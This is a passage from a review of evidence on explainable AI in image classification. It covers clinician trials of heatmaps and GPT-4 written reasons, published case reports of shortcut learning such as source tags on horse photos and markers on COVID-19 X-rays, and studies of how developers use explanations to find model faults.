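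*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a test of a model, related to BagNet, that screens retinal photographs for early eye disease caused by diabetes. Six ophthalmologists graded photographs without help, then with the model's prediction and confidence, and finally with up to 12 boxes around the patches that contributed most. The researchers warned them that some boxes might contain healthy tissue. Three of the six ophthalmologists co-wrote the paper, so the study is weak evidence about doctors who had no part in developing the system.

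### Written reasons from a language model

A radiologist can compare written reasons with the scan, which the participants in *Believing without Seeing* could not do. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All of them diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and CT or MRI images. One group had no help, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a vision-language model:

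- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons

Compared with no help, the single diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and the list raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. The step-by-step reasons raised it by 12.2 points, which was significantly better than the single diagnosis.

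However, asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasons also changed its answers. It was right on 80% of the cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, so the groups received advice that differed in accuracy as well as explanation. Spitzer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the explanation by keeping only cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. In these cases, radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasons, 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis, and the reasons had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this check excludes the cases where the model's help made more of a difference. When they kept every case and adjusted statistically for whether the output was correct, the step-by-step reasons were still significantly better than the single diagnosis.

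Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians notice the model's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time with step-by-step reasons, and followed a wrong first choice on the list 63% to 80% of the time. With a single diagnosis, they followed wrong ones 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether its brief explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasons may have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses, which they followed 91% to 94% of the time with those reasons and 81% to 90% of the time with a single diagnosis.

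### How much the explanation adds

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not significant.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations alongside the AI's predictions reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, significantly higher than the 79.1% reached by those who saw only predictions. Both groups detected 90.4% of diseased lungs, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of that detection rate and the share of healthy X-rays correctly cleared, so radiologists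 must have cleared about 77% of healthy X-rays with explanations and 68% without.

The table separates the effect of the advice from the added effect of the explanation. Some rows use ordinary accuracy and others balanced accuracy, so they are only roughly comparable. Bold marks added effects that the researchers report as significant.

| Participants and task | Effect of the advice | Added effect of the explanation |
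|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians, accurate model | +2.9 points | +1.5 points |
| 457 hospital clinicians, biased models | −11.3 points | +2.2 points |
| 116 clinicians, melanoma (2024) | +6.1 points | +0.9 points |
| 76 dermatologists, melanoma (2025) | Not measured | **+2.8 points** |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | +5.2 points | +0.8 points |
| Radiologists, lung lesions | Not reported | **+4.7 points** |
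| 101 radiologists, step-by-step reasons | +5.0 points | **+7.2 points** |
| 10 clinicians, age of a fetus | Error 7.8 days smaller | Error 1.4 days smaller |

Every measured effect of adding explanations to the advice was positive, so explanations do not seem to lower doctors' average accuracy. In trials that measured both effects, the advice usually improved accuracy more than the explanations did. The exception was the trial with written reasons, where the explained diagnoses were also more often correct. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the small gains may not be reliable.

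Fok and Weld would expect explanations to help radiologists find lesions, because a radiologist who is shown a suspicious spot can examine it. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an observation study of radiologists who judged how far a cancer had spread, is consistent with this. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions and notice errors there, and their confidence in the system fell when they found some. That explanation did not reveal errors in how the system combined the lesions into a stage. Radiologists most trusted the type that resembled their own clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort to use.

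Trust does not closely follow accuracy in these trials. Explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the 2024 trial without significantly improving accuracy, and left the sonographers' trust unchanged. Of the seven medical imaging studies covered by the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, four linked explanations to greater trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive.

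The evidence on expertise is also mixed. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience examining skin with a magnifying instrument gained slightly more from explanations (correlation 0.2). The 2025 study found no such relationship, but it measured experience by years as a dermatologist instead of how often someone used the instrument. Doctors who know the images well may still not benefit from heatmaps if they have never learned to read them.

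### What vignettes leave out

These studies made errors common to measure how doctors respond to them. Half of the predictions in the *JAMA* study came from biased models, and a quarter of the suggestions in the experiment with boxes were wrong. If a hospital's model were wrong once in 50 cases, a radiologist might see dozens of sound explanations before a misleading one. The experiment with boxes used eight X-rays, which is too few to show whether the radiologist would still be checking the boxes by then.

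Melanomas were also unusually common, making up half of the lesions in each melanoma study, whereas most lesions in a clinic are clearly benign. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas. If the 2025 gain of 2.8 points in balanced accuracy came entirely from melanomas, doctors would find about one more melanoma. If it came entirely from nevi, they would raise about 55 fewer false alarms, which a hospital would value very differently.

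Participants worked without the usual time pressure. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit, and the clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study had two weeks for each round and could pause. Boxes took almost four seconds less to consider than typical X-rays, which would save a radiologist in a busy department about six minutes over 100 images, but the radiologist may need some of that time to notice errors.

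Vignettes also leave out information and consequences that could make doctors more careful. The dermatologists could not ask about a patient's history, and no patient would suffer from a mistake. Overreliance in a real clinic might therefore be higher or lower than these studies found.

None of these trials followed doctors through months of use. Nicolson and colleagues note that clinicians might get better at using explanations or adjust their trust over time. Clinicians might also stop looking at the explanations. In Jain and colleagues' experiment with text, the benefit of AI help disappeared as raters gained practice. Doctors may also get little chance to learn from their mistakes, because a doctor who wrongly accepts a diagnosis of "nevus" and sends the patient home may not find out for months, if at all.

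## Case reports and interviews from practice

The doctors in those trials judged one image at a time, with an explanation that researchers had chosen. People who build and audit classifiers can look through thousands of images, choose their own tools, and alter a picture and run the model again. Case reports describe real faults they have found, and interviews show how developers use explanations in ordinary work.

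### The source tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers of everyday objects. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes that had been a standard benchmark for years. One classifier was a neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes the textures in several areas of a picture with a long list of numbers and takes a weighted sum of them. On horses, the network reached an average precision of 81.6% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5%. (A classifier scores 100% if it ranks every horse picture above all the others.)

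The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. For example, a unit with a share of 2 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 1.5 and 0.5. In the end, every pixel has a share, and the pixels' shares add up to the class score.

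The network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, but many of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps marked the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, a small copyright notice from a horse photography website. This classifier describes each area of the picture separately, which makes a cue in a fixed corner easy to learn.

The researchers first noticed the tag in single heatmaps, but checking a whole collection that way takes too long. They developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can look at a few from each. A program shrinks every heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 squares, links it to the most similar heatmaps, and works out how many separate groups the links form.

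The researchers worked out the number of groups from the matrix *L* = *D* − *W*. *W* has a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and 0 elsewhere, and the diagonal of *D* gives the number of links each heatmap has. The eigenvalues of *L* are a set of numbers that characterise the matrix, and the number of zeros among them equals the number of separate groups. Suppose two heatmaps mark horses and two mark tags, with a link inside each pair and none between the pairs. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the researchers looked for eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump to larger ones.

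The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse images fell into four groups. One group marked the horse and rider, one marked hurdles and other signs of a riding competition, and two marked the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. Grouping the photographs instead of the heatmaps did not separate the tagged pictures from the rest.

Editing the pictures confirmed the fault. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled the picture "horse", and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled that picture "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network.

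The network had a fault of its own, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. It accepts only square pictures, so they had padded the others with strips that repeated the border pixels. On aeroplane pictures these strips were usually plain blue, and one group of heatmaps highlighted them. When the researchers filled the strips in other ways, random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score most, and sky blue raised it for pictures without an aeroplane. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes, so this shortcut was weaker than the source tag.

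### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way, with positive and negative X-rays from different sources, to find out what such models learn. The 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific articles and from websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis.

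Testing the networks on X-rays from other hospitals showed that something was wrong. They lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain, and networks trained on the Spanish images did poorly on the first collection. Simpler models had the same problem. The loss remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them, so a difference in labelling did not explain it.

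These tests did not show which cues the networks used, but heatmaps suggested several. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, which are letters that label the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often changed the markers and image borders too. Because the generators learned from the two sets of X-rays and not from the classifiers, their images show only which cues a network could use. The classifiers changed their answers for the altered X-rays, but the lungs and markers changed together, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

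The researchers also edited single features of X-rays to test how much each one affected the model's predictions. When they swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray, where they tended to appear in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the markers, which had much smaller effects.

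DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a model can pass a test at another hospital and still rely on shortcuts. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, even in images from new hospitals. If sicker patients are X-rayed from the front everywhere, a model that uses the beam's direction will seem to work everywhere. Heatmaps or image edits might reveal the shortcut even though accuracy tests would miss it.

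A heatmap that highlights the lungs is weak evidence that a model is free of shortcuts. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a model by Bassi and Attux whose heatmaps matched areas that radiologists consider important, although experiments pointed to a bias in its data. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* (2022) presents Grad-CAM heatmaps of one slice with ordinary pneumonia and two with COVID-19, with captions stating that the model "is paying attention to relevant locations of the image". Three slices are too few to establish this for the model as a whole, and a heatmap that highlights the lungs does not show what the model responded to there.

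*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks built to detect a single kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones in a COVID-19 dataset, the shortcut is present in the data. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness affects the whole image, so a heatmap could highlight the lungs even if the model relied on sharpness.

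Checking the data can also reveal shortcuts before anyone trains a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason researchers had no clinically usable COVID-19 imaging models a year into the pandemic. Its tools summarise a collection of X-rays and pick out images for a person to review.

### Searching a network by text

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, let an auditor search a network for a suspected shortcut by typing its name. For each neuron (one of the network's internal features), a program collects the image pieces that activate it most. A version of CLIP, which handles both words and pictures, turns these pieces into lists of numbers, and the program averages them. It then scores how well the neuron matches a phrase such as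 "palm tree":

match = similarity(neuron, phrase) − similarity(neuron, empty phrase)

The auditor lists the valid concepts for a class and, separately, the shortcuts, and the program compares both lists with the neurons that matter most for that class. The auditor has to inspect by hand any neuron that matches neither list. For a network that detects melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues took the valid concepts from the ABCDE rule, a common guide to the cancer's visual signs.

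The most detailed example is the class "ox" in a standard ImageNet network. Inspecting unmatched neurons by hand revealed palm trees, Indian people and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. Carts also influenced the network's output.

To measure the effect, the researchers generated pictures of these things without an ox and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox pictures. Pictures showing only a palm tree, only a person or only a cart outscored a randomly chosen ox picture less than 2% of the time. Pictures of a person pulling a cart under palm trees did so about 9% of the time, and "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for more than half of them. The shortcut was therefore real, but each part had little effect alone. An auditor who had stopped at the list of neurons could easily have overestimated the shortcut's effect.

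Dreyer and colleagues also compared neurons against valid concepts for 26 other classes. In every class, some important neurons responded to something else, such as snow for "shovel" or a child for "screwdriver". This shows how common such associations are, but not how many errors they cause. The method depends on neurons that respond to one recognisable thing. In VGG-16, an older network, many neurons responded to several things, and the program could not match them clearly to either list.

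### What published cases leave out

An unsuccessful search for a model's faults rarely makes a publishable story. Suppose 100 teams each use heatmaps to examine a faulty model, and only the five that find the fault publish. Readers see five successes, just as they would if only five teams had searched and all had succeeded. Case reports therefore show that explanations can help people find real faults, but not how often they do.

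The blue strips on the aeroplane pictures are a rare published example of a problem that an earlier search missed. Without the later grouping of heatmaps, readers would know the neural network only as the sound model in a comparison with a faulty one.

The cases also don't show how well the investigators would have done without explanations. Lapuschkin and colleagues take the fact that the source tag went unnoticed for almost a decade as clear evidence that watching a model's behaviour is not enough. But the tag was visible on one in five horse pictures, and perhaps nobody had looked for it. Their stronger evidence is that the tagged pictures formed separate groups only when the program sorted heatmaps instead of photographs.

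The investigators were also unusually well prepared. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that two medical students pursuing doctorates in computer science carried out the COVID-19 audit. They knew where radiologists look for the disease. Some researchers already suspected that the models used irrelevant features, and an earlier study had found that models could detect pneumonia from text on X-rays.

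In the strongest cases, an edit or new data showed whether the suspected fault was real. Without such a test, it can be unclear whether anyone has repaired a fault. This was true of the skin-cancer classifier edited using Proto-RSet, whose accuracy barely changed.

### Developers looking for faults in a bird classifier

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) studied developers who had less time and were not looking for a particular fault. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, 18 people with machine learning experience each spent an hour examining a classifier of ten bird species. Six had little or no experience with image models. In the scenario, an intern had built the classifier and left, and the participant had to decide whether a company could release it.

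The researchers had planted several faults. Every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, for instance, and every pine grosbeak was a red male, although the females are yellow. Participants could see which species the classifier confused, look at SmoothGrad heatmaps, and read what expert birdwatchers would look for. They could also read statistics about the concepts in the highlighted regions, such as how often "cactus" appeared when the classifier answered "Gila woodpecker". Crowd workers had named these concepts from the heatmaps.

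Two thirds of the participants searched successfully. On average they found 3.5 faults with suitable repairs, and the best found seven. Several proposed precise remedies, such as separate classes for male and female grosbeaks. Three experienced participants found fewer than two faults. The researchers left them out of the charts because these participants had not wanted to look for faults in the features the model used.

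These results show that developers can diagnose planted faults with such a tool, but not how much the explanations helped, because no participant worked with only the pictures and predictions, and the researchers pointed out four specific errors in each session. Participants also described their repairs but did not retrain the classifier to test them.

Participants concentrated on species that the classifier often got wrong. They tended to miss faults behind correct predictions, such as its use of water to recognise hooded mergansers, unless the researchers prompted them or they came across one while investigating something else. Rare errors were also difficult to explain. Only two participants, both experienced, suggested a plausible cause for the one lesser goldfinch that the classifier had labelled a hairy woodpecker.

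Some participants accepted a plausible explanation too quickly. One decided from a few pictures that the classifier relied too much on colour, found more that seemed to confirm this, and stopped searching. Others assumed that whatever a heatmap marked on a correctly labelled bird must be a good reason for the label. Only two people asked how the program made the heatmaps, and nobody considered that the highlighted pixels might be partly noise. Four questioned the concept statistics. One concern was that a crowd worker's name for a highlighted patch might not match what the model responded to there.

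### What developers say they do

*Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 18 practitioners from industry and public organisations, all with at least three years of experience. The practitioners explained how they would examine an imaginary classifier that names rooms for blind people. In the scenario, an intern had trained it on bright, professional-looking photographs from the web, so it might fail on ordinary snapshots. The researchers had already held 18 interviews with a similar scenario to design the bird tool, so the two papers may draw on some of the same conversations.

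Almost the only explanations that interviewees used were heatmaps, and they used them for four purposes:

- to look for features behind wrong predictions
- to judge from the general shape of the heatmaps whether the network had learned its training pictures too closely
- to make a last check before release
- to show clients why the model works

The last two uses are the riskiest, because they come after the developer has decided the model is good. One interviewee described measuring success by accuracy and then using explanations to show clients what a successful model looks at. Another would not look at heatmaps if accuracy was high enough, and so could miss a shortcut like the source tag.

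Only three of the 18 interviewees described testing a suspected cause of an error directly, by altering pictures or finding suitable new ones. One of them would cover everything in a kitchen photograph that was not white, to see whether the network used white as a sign of a kitchen. Most of the others would change the data or the model and see whether accuracy improved. That can take much longer than altering a picture, and it can't confirm the suspected cause, since new training pictures may raise accuracy for other reasons.

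Three quarters of the interviewees with moderate or extensive experience of image models discussed searching for hidden faults only when the interviewer raised it. Only two of the 18 worried that the pictures the classifier would be used on might differ from the training pictures in things like brightness. Because the classifier was imaginary, the interviewees were saying what they would do, and they may be more careful with their own product. The interviews also predate recent tools that search for shortcuts automatically.

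### Why experts may succeed where study participants fail

In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiment, explanations did not lead uninformed participants to reject a classifier with a planted shortcut. The case reports are compatible with that result because the investigators in them had a different task. Participants had to judge the classifier from the pictures provided, whereas investigators could follow up many suspicions and discard the wrong ones. Suppose heatmaps suggest 20 cues, only one of which is a real shortcut, and testing each cue by editing pictures takes ten minutes. An engineer could test all 20 in under three and a half hours and find the shortcut, while a participant who had to trust the heatmaps would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

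Looking at heatmaps for many images also helps. A bright corner in one heatmap could be noise, but the same bright corner across many horse pictures needs an explanation. A background shortcut can still look reasonable in every picture, because birds, for example, do appear against the sky.

Investigators can also choose test images that make hidden faults produce errors. Participants in the bird study tended to miss the water in the merganser images because the predictions were right. Predictions were also right in some of the earlier experiments with planted shortcuts. On the Spanish X-rays, however, many hidden faults led to wrong answers, so DeGrave and colleagues knew that the networks had a problem and could use heatmaps for the narrower task of suggesting causes worth testing.

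Whether people find a fault depends as much on the kind of fault as on who is looking. The source tag, the blue strips and the laterality markers each appear in a distinct part of the picture, as did the planted tags that heatmaps revealed best. Sharpness and contrast are not confined to one area, and finding them in COVIDx required purpose-built detectors. Experts with plenty of time may therefore miss the same kinds of fault as study participants if they rely only on heatmaps.
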